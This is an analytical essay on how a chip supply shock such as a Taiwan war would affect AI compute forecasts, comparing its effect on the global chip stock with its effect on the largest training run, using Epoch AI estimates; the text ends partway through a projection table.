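# After a chip supply shock: should AI timeline models cut global compute or only the largest training run?

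## Why does it matter which compute figure a supply shock reduces?

A chip supply shock is a sudden loss of much of the world's production of AI chips, lasting months or years. The usual example is a war over Taiwan, where most of those chips are made. A shock would cut the supply of new chips, but the chips already in data centres would keep running, and the largest AI training project uses only a small part of them. The forecast delay in reaching a given level of AI ability can therefore be very different depending on whether a model applies the shock to the world's total computing power or to the largest single project.

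### AI chips, training runs and timeline models

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic that AI models require. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known kinds. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Some chips are far more powerful than others, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power, or "compute", of a single Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022 that performs about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions or multiplications, per second.

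A training run is the long calculation that turns data into a working model. Its size is the total number of FLOP it takes:

size of run = number of chips × top speed of each chip × fraction of that speed achieved × seconds of training

The largest-run trend is the growth over time in the FLOP used by the biggest single training run. In an example from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, 1,000 H100s running for two months at 30% of their top speed perform more than 10^24 FLOP. The largest run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, which trained xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

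A timeline model is a quantitative model that forecasts when AI will reach a stated capability. Most such models rely heavily on compute, for two reasons. First, developers who trained with more computing power and more data have consistently got better systems, a pattern that Epoch AI's *AI scaling* treats as central to AI progress. Second, forecasters can measure compute in FLOP and extrapolate the trend, which they can't do with insight.

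The simplest timeline models choose a training run size that should be enough for a given capability and extrapolate the growth trend to estimate when runs will reach it. *A compute-based framework*, an essay in this tradition, put the run that would produce transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did) at around 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. That is 200,000 times the size of Grok 4's run, a gap that fivefold annual growth would close in about seven and a half years.

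Better algorithms shorten the wait, because they let a developer get the same result from less arithmetic. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), the researchers estimate this gain at about 3.5-fold a year. Multiply the two rates and progress runs at 17.5-fold a year, which brings the wait down to a little over four years. (The essay's author attached a standard deviation of about three factors of ten to that 10^32, so the dates illustrate the method and nothing more.)

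So a loss of compute would slow progress in a forecast of this kind without stopping it. The size of the slowdown depends on how much weight the forecast gives to compute and how much to algorithms. The forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, credited better algorithms with about half of past progress, according to *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI*, which reworks the scenario for a world in which China invades. But algorithmic progress also depends on chips, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. The compute used for this is called experiment compute.

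### Stock and production

The global compute stock is the combined computing power of all the AI chips installed and working at a given date. Chip production is the computing power of the new chips that factories add over a period. A supply shock directly reduces production, which only slows the growth of the stock.

That missing growth would be large. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025, which means about two-thirds of the compute at the end of the year had been added during it. Epoch AI also reports that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

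A toy world has one factory and 100 chips that never wear out. The biggest training run uses 1 chip. In normal times, the factory's output doubles the stock every year, and the biggest run doubles too. Then the factory closes for three years, after which the stock goes back to doubling every year.

| Year | Stock, no closure | Biggest run, no closure | Stock, with closure | Biggest run if it stays at 1% of the stock | Biggest run if it keeps doubling |
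|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 400 | 4 | 100 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 800 | 8 | 100 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 16 | 200 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 32 | 400 | 4 | 32 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 64 | 800 | 8 | 64 |
| 7 | 12,800 | 128 | 1,600 | 16 | 128 |

Suppose a capability arrives when a training run reaches 16 chips. Without the factory closure, that happens in year 4. With the closure, it happens in year 7 if the largest run keeps its 1% share, but still in year 4 if the developer keeps doubling the run by taking over existing chips. The implied delay, which is the gap between a model's forecast dates with and without the shock, is therefore three years in the first case and zero in the second, even though the factory closes for the same length of time in both.

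If the factory never reopened, the doubling would have to stop. The run could grow from 1 chip to 64 in six doublings, but the seventh would need 128 chips and the world has only 100. In practice the limit would come sooner, because no developer is likely to obtain every chip. If the best-placed developer could obtain 20, the biggest run could grow 20-fold, or slightly more than four doublings. This multiple, called the headroom, is how many times larger than today's biggest run a run could be if it used the largest share of existing chips that one developer could obtain.

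Some of the other 99 chips were doing inference, which means running finished models to serve users, and the rest were running experiments. A developer who reassigns these chips gives up that work.

### How far production depends on Taiwan

According to Epoch AI, a leading AI chip needs a logic die that does the arithmetic, stacks of fast memory, and a packaging step called CoWoS that joins the two. The memory comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Taiwan dominates the logic and packaging, mainly through one company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

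TSMC produces more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *Taiwan's semiconductor success* (2026), but that share includes its factories outside Taiwan. A 2026 Bloomberg Economics study of conflict scenarios found that losing the island would remove 62% of the world's supply of cutting-edge logic, based on 2024 capacity. That figure covers cutting-edge logic of every kind. For AI chips, the dependence on Taiwan is probably closer to 90% than to 62%, because TSMC makes nearly all of them. The main exception is Huawei's chips, which made up about 6% of AI chips in 2025.

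Packaging may be a tighter constraint than logic. According to Epoch AI's figures, the four largest AI chip designers took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. In a logic shortage, manufacturers outside Taiwan could in principle switch factory lines from phone processors to AI chips, though slowly, since moving a design to another company's process takes years. Packaging capacity can't be reallocated in this way because AI chips already use nearly all of it. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* points out that, as of early 2026, chips from TSMC's Arizona plant still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. A blockade of Taiwan then would have cut off the American output too.

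This is changing slowly. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the first Arizona factory is ramping up production and that the second was due to start receiving equipment in the last quarter of 2026. TSMC also plans two advanced packaging plants there by 2028, according to TVBS News. In June it signed a ten-year agreement with the packaging firm Amkor to expand capacity in the state. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the chairman, C.C. Wei, added $100 billion to the company's Arizona plans, which now total $265 billion. He also said TSMC was building 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan.

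A shock late in the decade would remove a somewhat smaller fraction of the world's advanced chip production than one in 2027, but still more than half. Investors cited in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026) expect factories abroad to hold about 20% of TSMC's capacity by 2028. SemiMedia reports that TrendForce forecasts Taiwan's share of the world's advanced output at about 55% in 2030.

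### Two ways to put the shock into a model

One way to model a supply shock is to apply it to the global compute stock. The modeller estimates how many chips the world will have after production drops and assigns a share of them to the largest run, so the run stops growing when the stock does. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* uses this structure. It projects that between 20 million and 400 million H100e will be available for training in 2030, then derives the largest feasible run after allowing for the chips that rival labs and paying users would take up. The study did not consider war, but if a war were added to its calculation, the largest run would shrink with the chip supply.

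The other way is to apply the shock only to the largest-run trend and estimate how the loss of new chips would change it. At first the trend might not change, because a leading developer or a state could consolidate existing chips, meaning bring them together by rental, purchase, internal reallocation or compulsion, until the headroom ran out. Epoch AI's researchers drew nearly this distinction when writing about a more gradual constraint, the lengthening wait for data centres and factories. They expected the wait to slow the growth of a lab's total stock of compute, but thought training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two if labs gave training a larger fraction of what they had. In that case a lab reallocates its own chips, whereas after a war the strongest buyer might also be able to use other people's.

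The choice matters because a supply shock can make global compute and the largest training run grow at different rates, and past data are little use for estimating how far they would diverge. In years without a shock, a modeller can use either figure as a proxy for the other because they grow at similar rates. According to Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the computing power behind leading training runs grew about 2.4-fold a year and the world's stock of Nvidia compute about 2.3-fold.

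One complication for the second approach is that using more chips accounts for only part of the past growth in training runs. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an estimate that about 40% of that growth came from more chips, 27% from better chips and 33% from training for longer. After a shock, better chips mostly stop arriving. Longer training has a limit too, because Epoch AI calculates that runs beyond about nine months stop making economic sense, and on recent trends developers reach that point around 2027. A developer who wanted to hold the old fivefold pace would then have to rely on the number of chips, gathering existing ones faster than it used to add new ones, and would use up the headroom sooner.

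Hardly anyone has explicitly argued for one approach over the other, so readers have to infer each forecaster's position from how the model works. Many forecasters leave the shock out. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes this omission, citing a prediction market that at the time gave a 37% chance of an invasion before 2030, and asks for models of how a conflict would affect AI. The essay treats the problem mainly as one of lost production. It discusses the installed base in a footnote, which suggests that if both sides' factories went down, the larger existing American stock might be an advantage. One commenter expects the US government to merge the AI companies after an invasion.

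The choice depends on what drives AI progress. If capability follows the size of the final training run, the second approach is closer to the truth for as long as the headroom lasts, and a model tied to the stock exaggerates the delay. If progress depends more on thousands of experiments, or on the money and data that come from serving users, then a bigger run on a frozen stock takes chips away from those activities, and the first approach looks better. Depending on which is right, the same war could move a forecast by years or hardly at all. Much also depends on the biggest run's share of chips, which the toy world assumed to be 1%. At that share the run has room to double six times, but at 30% it could double only once.

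## How much of the world's AI compute does the largest training run use?

The largest training run probably uses a few percent of the world's AI compute. The biggest run with a published size estimate produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and it used 2 or 3% of the AI chips running at the time. Nobody outside the leading labs knows how big the largest run was in late 2026. If it followed the trend, it used 3 or 4% of a much larger stock of chips.

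Nearly all the evidence comes from Epoch AI, which spent much of 2026 estimating how many AI chips exist, who owns them and who uses them. The estimates are most reliable for the world as a whole and become less reliable as they narrow to a single training run.

### The world's chips

Chip companies seldom publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the numbers from financial data. For Nvidia, it splits the company's reported revenue among chip models using remarks from earnings calls, then divides each model's share by its price. It checks the result against the shipment totals that Nvidia occasionally discloses. It converts chip counts to H100 equivalents (H100e) by comparing peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, which is low-precision and common in AI. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million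 H100e.

AI chips sold by the end of 2025 totaled about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 4.5 million of that came in the last three months of the year. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* attributes 2.96 million of those to Nvidia and 0.98 million to Google, with much smaller amounts from AMD, Amazon and Huawei. Most estimates for individual chips could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The database also omits small manufacturers and still counts retired chips, though retirements matter little while most of the stock is less than two years old.

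Some of those chips weren't running yet. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took it about three months, and by the end of the year it had cut that to weeks. On the other hand, overheating racks held up many of Nvidia's GB200 systems for months in early 2025. If chips start work one quarter after their sale, 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. If they take two quarters, it was 12 million. (After a supply shock the chips still in boxes would count too, since owners could go on installing them.)

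If sales keep growing at the trend rate of 2.5-fold a year, they would rise from 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.7, 7.1 and 9.0 million in the first three quarters of 2026. Cumulative sales would then reach about 42 million by the end of September and 53 million by the end of December. With the same installation lags, roughly 33 to 42 million H100e would be running at the end of 2026.

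One part of this projection can be checked. The trend implies that Google's TPUs should have added about 1.9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million. The projected total could still be too high, because sales growth shows some signs of having slowed since 2024. Those signs aren't statistically significant, though, and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

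### One developer's chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. But the number of chips a company owns doesn't reliably show how many it can train on. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent chips from cloud companies and own hardly any. Google and Meta own millions but use a large part of them for things other than training.

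Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore estimates use. OpenAI is the easiest case because it has published the power capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The researchers assume that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, and divide the power capacity by the power each chip needs inside a server. That gives 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

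The main doubt is whether OpenAI's gigawatt figures cover only the computing equipment or the whole building, including cooling. The researchers give a 10% chance that they cover the whole building, which would lower the estimate. A separate calculation, based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill and typical rental prices, gives 1.64 million. Both methods probably miss the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might increase the total by as much as a quarter.

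The estimates for the other labs involve more guesswork. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which about 69% were running, and perhaps 46% of those were used by its AI lab, Google DeepMind. That gives DeepMind 1.58 million, with an interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million. The 46% is based on a statement by Google's finance chief that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, plus rough guesses about how much of each half DeepMind uses. The estimate for Anthropic is 1.19 million, based mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's power capacity. Meta's AI lab had about 1.0 million and xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had about 0.6 million.

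Those five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the world's running chips if 16 million were running and 51% if 12 million were. So Epoch AI's conclusion in May, that the five labs together probably had less than half, holds unless installation was slow. OpenAI alone had 11 to 15%. Much of the compute outside the five labs ran the recommender systems that pick posts and advertisements at Meta and Google. Smaller language-model developers, companies running open-weight models (which anyone can download), and people working on video, biology and robotics also used some of it.

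These figures have changed a lot in a year. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 total, according to testimony by its president, Greg Brockman. Because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar, Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple. If capacity grows three- to fourfold, OpenAI would have 5 to 7 million H100e at the end of 2026, or roughly a sixth of the world's running chips.

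Anthropic's compute is harder to estimate. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $6.8 billion on cloud compute in all of 2025. At $1.50 per H100e per hour, that quarterly spending would rent about 3 million H100e, whereas a fourfold rise in capacity would give nearly 5 million. Some of Anthropic's chips cost far more than $1.50 an hour, which would lower the first estimate. In May it agreed to pay SpaceX $15 billion a year for all of the Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 280,000 H100e, and part of a second one. SpaceXAI still had about 1.1 million H100e for its own use in mid-2026.

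### From research compute to the largest run

Only part of a lab's compute goes to building new models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. An even split implies that OpenAI was using about 900,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) for R&D at the end of 2025.

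Final training runs use only part of a developer's R&D compute. Most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments. Epoch AI also compared compute spending at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, with the estimated cost of the final runs for models each released a quarter later, because companies pay for training months before release. The pattern was broadly the same as at OpenAI, with final runs accounting for a minority of the spending.

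The largest training run with a published compute estimate is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in September 2026, but that list was out of date on at least one point. It named a data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 700,000 H100e, as the largest known, when SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had already reached about 1.1 million. Developers also disclose much less than they used to, and there has been little data on the training compute of closed models since early 2025, so Grok 4's figure is best treated as a lower bound on the size of the largest run.

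The share of chips that a run takes can be worked out from the size of the run:

FLOP per H100e in 100 days = 10^15 per second × 40% of top speed × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^21

Sixteen million H100e could therefore perform about 5.5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, and Grok 4's training run equals 0.9% of that. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e could perform about 5.9 × 10^27 FLOP in the same time, and Grok 4's run equals a little over 8% of that. A run of that size would occupy about 145,000 H100e for 100 days.

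| Chips counted, end of 2025 | H100e | Share needed for a Grok 4-sized run |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold | 20 million | 0.7% |
| AI chips running | 12–16 million | 0.9–1.2% |
| Five leading labs | 6.1 million | 2.4% |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 8% |
| OpenAI's R&D | about 0.9 million | 16% |

The run would take a smaller share of a full year's compute than the last row shows, because it lasts 100 days and research goes on all year. A run of this size would have used about 9% of OpenAI's R&D compute for 2025.

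The assumptions behind the 145,000 chips matter, but not hugely. If a lab gets 30% of top speed out of its chips, as in the previous section's example, the run needs 193,000. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would reduce the number needed. The 10^15 operations per second used here is the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and the chip is about twice as fast in 8-bit, so a lab that can train in 8-bit needs as few as half the chips for the same number of operations.

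Meta disclosed a chip count, which allows a check without these assumptions. Its largest known run of 2025 used 32,000 H100s to train Llama 4 Behemoth, a model it never released. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had about 560,000 H100e in operation at the end of 2024, about 250,000 of them for its AI lab. So the run used 13% of the lab's chips, 6% of the company's and well under 1% of the world's.

### Matching the dates

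Comparing Grok 4 with the world's chip stock in December 2025 understates its share, because xAI had finished training it months earlier. The stock tripled during 2025, so it was just under 7 million H100e at the start of the year. Allowing for installation time, perhaps 5 to 7 million H100e were running in March 2025, when Grok 4 was probably in training.

| Share of chips needed for a Grok 4-sized run | March 2025 | December 2025 | Late 2026 |
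|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2–3% | about 1% | 0.3–0.4% |
| OpenAI | about 26% | 8% | 2–3% |
| xAI / SpaceXAI | about 60% | 24% | about 13% |

The run's share falls by a factor of six or more across the world row, although the run is the same size in every cell. The figure of about 1% compares an early-2025 run with an end-of-2025 stock, so it exaggerates the slack that existed when xAI trained the model. xAI itself had little slack, as the bottom row shows. Epoch AI dates Colossus 1's growth to 200,000 H100e to February 2025, and at 40% of top speed a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have occupied the whole site for 72 days. xAI would have needed someone else's chips to make its run several times bigger that spring.

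The right-hand column has the opposite problem because it compares an old run with new chips. Epoch AI estimates that training runs grow fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. If runs grow fivefold a year from Grok 4's release, a run in December 2026 would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP (3.6 to 6.3 × 10^27 across the interval). A run that size would occupy about 1.4 million H100e for 100 days, which is 3 or 4% of the world's running chips and 20 to 28% of OpenAI's.

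Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre, at 1.5 million H100e. The run would just about fit there if the site did nothing else for more than three months. Epoch AI's data centre pages put the capacity at only 1.1 million, which would be too small. At OpenAI, the run would take around half of the chips devoted to R&D, assuming chips are still split evenly between R&D and inference. A lab might well prefer to train for longer on fewer chips, use 8-bit arithmetic, or settle for a smaller run. The true share in late 2026 is therefore somewhere between 0.3%, if no run has been larger than Grok 4's, and about 4%. The upper part of that range seems much more likely, given how fast the labs' stocks of chips have grown.

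At 4%, the run could double between four and five times before it needed every running chip in the world, compared with more than six times at the toy world's 1%. These counts don't account for how much of the other 96% a single developer could get.

### Growth of the run, the stock and sales

Three growth rates are easy to confuse. The compute used in the leading training runs grows fivefold a year, the world's stock of AI compute grew threefold in 2025, and quarterly chip sales, which add to that stock, grow 2.5-fold a year.

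The stock can grow faster than sales. In 2025 it roughly tripled, from just under 7 million H100e to 20 million, which means vendors sold about 13 million that year, 2.7 times as many as in 2024. The stock grew faster because the 2024 sales were added to a very small base, after quarterly sales had surged sixfold in 2023 by Epoch AI's estimate. As recent chips make up more of the stock, its growth rate falls towards that of sales. In the projection above, the stock grows about 2.65-fold in 2026, and Epoch AI reported in November that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

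Higher spending and better performance per dollar account for the growth in sales of AI computing power. The largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that the computing power sold grows about 2.5-fold a year.

With runs growing fivefold a year and the stock growing 2.6- to threefold, the largest run's share should nearly double every year if measured in FLOP over a fixed 100 days. Its share of the world's chips grows more slowly, because Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in runs to longer training. Without that third, runs would grow about 2.9-fold a year (5 to the power of two-thirds), which is close to the growth of the stock. The largest run may therefore have occupied a fairly steady share of the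 world's chips, even as its share of FLOP rose.

That can't last beyond about 2027, when training runs reach their maximum useful length. If the largest run then started from 4% of the world's chips and kept growing fivefold a year through chips alone, in a little over two years it would need more than a lab with a sixth of the world's chips could supply, unless that lab's share kept rising.

### Why the gap is closing

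The leading labs' shares have been rising. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and the stock grew more slowly, at least in 2025. Epoch AI illustrates where this leads with two labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, that together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. Their combined share then grows by a third each year:

share after n years = 20% × (4/3)^n

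The share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five years. If four or five labs were growing at this rate instead of two, the unused compute would run out sooner.

The first year of data roughly matches the illustration. The estimates above put the two labs' combined compute at 8 to 12 million H100e at the end of 2026, out of 33 to 42 million running, which is around a quarter. The formula gives 27% after one year. This is weak confirmation, because the top of each lab's range assumes the same fourfold growth as the illustration. Anthropic's spending on compute, which has been growing about fourfold a year, is better evidence.

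A lack of money has not held the labs back so far. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic has also benefited from borrowing by others. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company that buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, and lenders put another $15.2 billion into five data centres to house them. Broadcom and Google agreed to cover some of the losses if the payments stop. Much of this financing was arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, and the analysis concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading labs' growth.

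There are reasons to doubt that the two labs will reach 80%. Cloud companies have already promised much of the remaining compute to other customers under long contracts, and Anthropic and OpenAI had to compete for what was left in a year when the hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30%. Demand for open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, which use chips outside the leading labs, may also be growing quickly. For the two labs to reach 80%, Google and Meta would have to either give up the use of chips that earn them a lot of advertising revenue or build less compute than their competitors.

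Even if the labs keep growing faster than everyone else, they can do so only until they hold most of the chips. After that, a lab's compute can't grow much faster than the world's. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI sped up economic growth dramatically. On the illustration's numbers, the labs hold most of the chips by around 2030, so a lab facing a supply shock then would have far fewer outside chips to gather than one facing it in 2027.

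## What happens to the installed chips when production stops?

The installed chips would keep running, and their number would grow for about a year as owners installed chips they had already bought. After that, breakdowns would slowly shrink the stock. On middling assumptions, three years after a shock at the start of 2027, the world would have slightly more working chips than when the shock began.

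The accounting is simple:

stock next year = stock this year + pipeline + residual production − failures − retirements

The pipeline consists of chips that buyers have received or paid for but not yet switched on. Residual production is what factories outside the affected area can still make. Failures are chips that break beyond repair, and retirements are working chips that their owners switch off.

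### The pipeline

If the trend holds, vendors will have sold roughly 53 million H100e by the end of 2026. Of these, 11 million would be sold but not yet in use if the lag between sale and first use is one quarter, and 20 million if it is two. The lag therefore greatly affects the size of the installed stock on the day of the shock, but hardly affects its size a year later, when owners will have installed nearly all the chips.

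Nobody has measured the lag between a chip's recorded sale and its installation well. Epoch AI assumed three months when it estimated Nvidia's installed base in early 2025, and tried one and six months as alternatives. The lag might be longer because, as Epoch AI points out, Nvidia sometimes records a sale when it ships to a server maker, before the cloud company has received anything. Some server makers assemble servers in Taiwan, so some chips that have been sold but not yet installed could be stuck there.

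Half-finished chips in Taiwanese factories don't count as part of the pipeline, and a war would probably destroy or strand them. The loss would most affect the newest designs. Nvidia had started shipping its Rubin chips by October 2026, but Epoch AI found no Rubin sales in its accounts up to July, so if a shock stopped production in early 2027, the world's stock would include few of them.

### What other factories could still make

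China has the only large AI chip industry designed to work without Taiwan, but Huawei got logic dies from TSMC and imported its high-bandwidth memory until the United States tightened its export controls. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates Huawei's 2025 output at about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That was about 4% of the computing power sold worldwide. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 chips, which would be worth 70,000 to 150,000 H100e depending on the mix of models. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* suggests that this count includes only chips with an entirely Chinese supply chain. Bloomberg reported plans to double production of Huawei's better chip in 2026, so a plausible range for China after a shock is 100,000 to 1 million H100e a year.

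TSMC's Arizona site could in principle make far more AI dies, because AI chips use only a small share of the world's advanced logic capacity. But until the site's packaging plants open, around 2028, most of those dies could not be packaged. Intel has its own packaging method, but designers would have to adapt their chips to it first. Even by 2030, TSMC's American investments may shift only about 15% of production, according to estimates in Wccftech's *Big Tech Now Sees Relying Solely on Taiwan For Their Chip Needs as a 'Death Trap'*.

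Samsung and Intel can both make advanced logic, but they buy materials from Taiwanese suppliers, and Nvidia's and Google's current designs are built around TSMC's processes. A commenter on the forum post *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* estimates that designing an AI chip takes 1.5 to 2 years. The post's author thinks it takes longer, because designers work from plans laid years ahead. Either way, redesigned chips would reach data centres in the third year at the earliest.

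All of this assumes that the damage is limited to Taiwan. South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory, and Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China wants to destroy TSMC instead of capturing it* reports a view that an invasion would take South Korean chipmakers out of the market too. Without that memory, even an Arizona factory with its own packaging plant couldn't complete AI chips that need it. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* also raises the possibility that China and the United States would disable each other's factories. Residual production could then fall close to zero.

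### How long production would stay down

Published estimates run from nothing to 15 years, mostly because they describe different events.

At the mild end, the Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario in which Beijing forces ships and aircraft bound for Taiwan to stop in China first, but promises TSMC's customers that their shipments are safe. Factories keep running, and China gains influence over who gets the chips. Wccftech's *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition* covers a war game with a short interruption. Losing two months of production at the late-2026 rate would mean about 7 million fewer H100e. That is less than the pipeline, so the stock might never stop growing.

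For a shooting war, by contrast, *Taiwan war timelines* cites an estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. That estimate covers only the gap in technology, and a firm that can make one good chip still needs factories to make millions. The same essay cites a much worse forecast, in which world microprocessor production falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. This assumes that war or an embargo removes Taiwan's whole chip industry, including the engineers, and that the rest of the world has to relearn what they knew. The forecast dates from 2022, before TSMC's Arizona factories had produced anything, and it's hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's finding that 38% of cutting-edge logic capacity is now off the island. But it is right about the engineers, because TSMC's advantage lies partly in what a fairly small number of people know, and spending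 more can't rebuild that knowledge.

Collins and Erickson (2024), in *Annexation of Taiwan*, expect a forced unification to disrupt supply chains "for years to come", but don't give a number of years. They think fighting or an embargo would probably cause a worse chip shortage than the pandemic did.

The best precedent for how long a new factory takes is TSMC's first in Arizona. TSMC announced it in May 2020 and took about five years to produce chips there, even with its staff, suppliers and home factories intact. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* uses this history to argue that it is already too late for new factories to make a difference if AI advances quickly. A decision to build now would affect output around the end of the decade.

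This argument is mostly right about building factories, and it is a good reason to expect little replacement production in the first three years of a shock. It doesn't apply to losing factories, because a destroyed factory stops adding chips within months, while a new one takes years to start. Those early months matter because the stock is so young, with about 60% of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2026 having been sold during that year. The author was writing about policies to move production between countries, not about war, and conceded in the comments that the post had understated how much the location of production matters.

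After a serious war, production outside Taiwan would probably take three to five years to recover to near its old level, though factories and packaging plants already under construction would provide some relief sooner. Losing the engineers as well could extend the recovery to a decade.

### How fast chips fail

The two best-known records of chip failures disagree by a factor of three. Researchers who followed 18,688 Nvidia chips in the Titan supercomputer for six years found an average of 2.9 years between failures per chip. Meta recorded 268 GPU-related failures among 16,384 H100s over 54 days of training Llama 3.1:

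16,384 chips × 54 days ÷ 268 failures ≈ 3,300 days, or 9 years per failure

Epoch AI treats both figures as lower bounds on how long chips last, because many of these faults stop a training run without destroying the chip, and a technician can restart the machine or replace a part. For its own estimate, it chose a value between them, an average life of five years with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. On that assumption, about 9% of chips fail within three years, 25% within four and half within five.

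The assumed average chip lifetime had little effect on Epoch AI's results. When the researchers reran the analysis, Nvidia's installed base in early 2025 came to about 3 million H100e with a three-year average life and 4 million with a nine-year one. Its growth rate stayed at 2.3-fold a year in both cases, because most of the chips were too new to have failed. After a shock, the whole stock ages without new chips to offset failures, so the assumed lifetime matters much more.

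### Why owners would keep old chips

Companies normally retire many chips that still work, because newer ones do more arithmetic with the same electricity and floor space. Older chips lose value as a result. A100s and H100s sold for about half their original price two years after release. Once new chips stop arriving, owners have nothing better to replace their old ones with.

Running costs wouldn't force many retirements either. Epoch AI counts the A100, a 2020 chip, as about 0.32 of an H100, and assumes in a worked example that it draws 1,000 watts inside a server. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for enough A100s to equal one H100e costs about 32 cents an hour before cooling, while an H100e might rent for $1.50 an hour even without a shortage. Retirements after a shock would probably be close to zero, apart from chips that owners remove to use as spares.

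Spare parts limit how long owners can keep the installed chips running. Technicians can't repair a cracked logic die or a dead memory stack, because the factory seals them into one package, so they usually replace the module. After a shock, the only new modules would be those already in stock. Once those ran out, owners would have to take parts from other machines, so three broken servers might yield two working ones.

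A server can also stop working because a cheap part fails and can't be replaced, since its power supplies, network cards and cooling systems contain ordinary chips. Companies tend to keep small stocks of these. During the 2021 shortage, the US Commerce Secretary said that American companies were holding about five days' worth of chips. But AI companies could outbid almost anyone for a part such as a power controller, so washing machine manufacturers would run out before they did.

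### A three-year path

Suppose Taiwan's production stops for three years from 1 January 2027. Owners install all the chips in the pipeline in the first year and retire nothing. Chips last five years on average, as in Epoch AI's default. Chinese factories add 0.5 million H100e a year, and factories elsewhere add nothing in 2027, 1 million in 2028 and 3 million in 2029, which is about a tenth of what the world sold in 2026. These production figures are guesses, but they fit the packaging and design delays above.

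| Million H100e | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running at start of year | 42 | 52 | 50 |
| Pipeline | +11 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual production | +0.5 | +1.5 | +3.5 |
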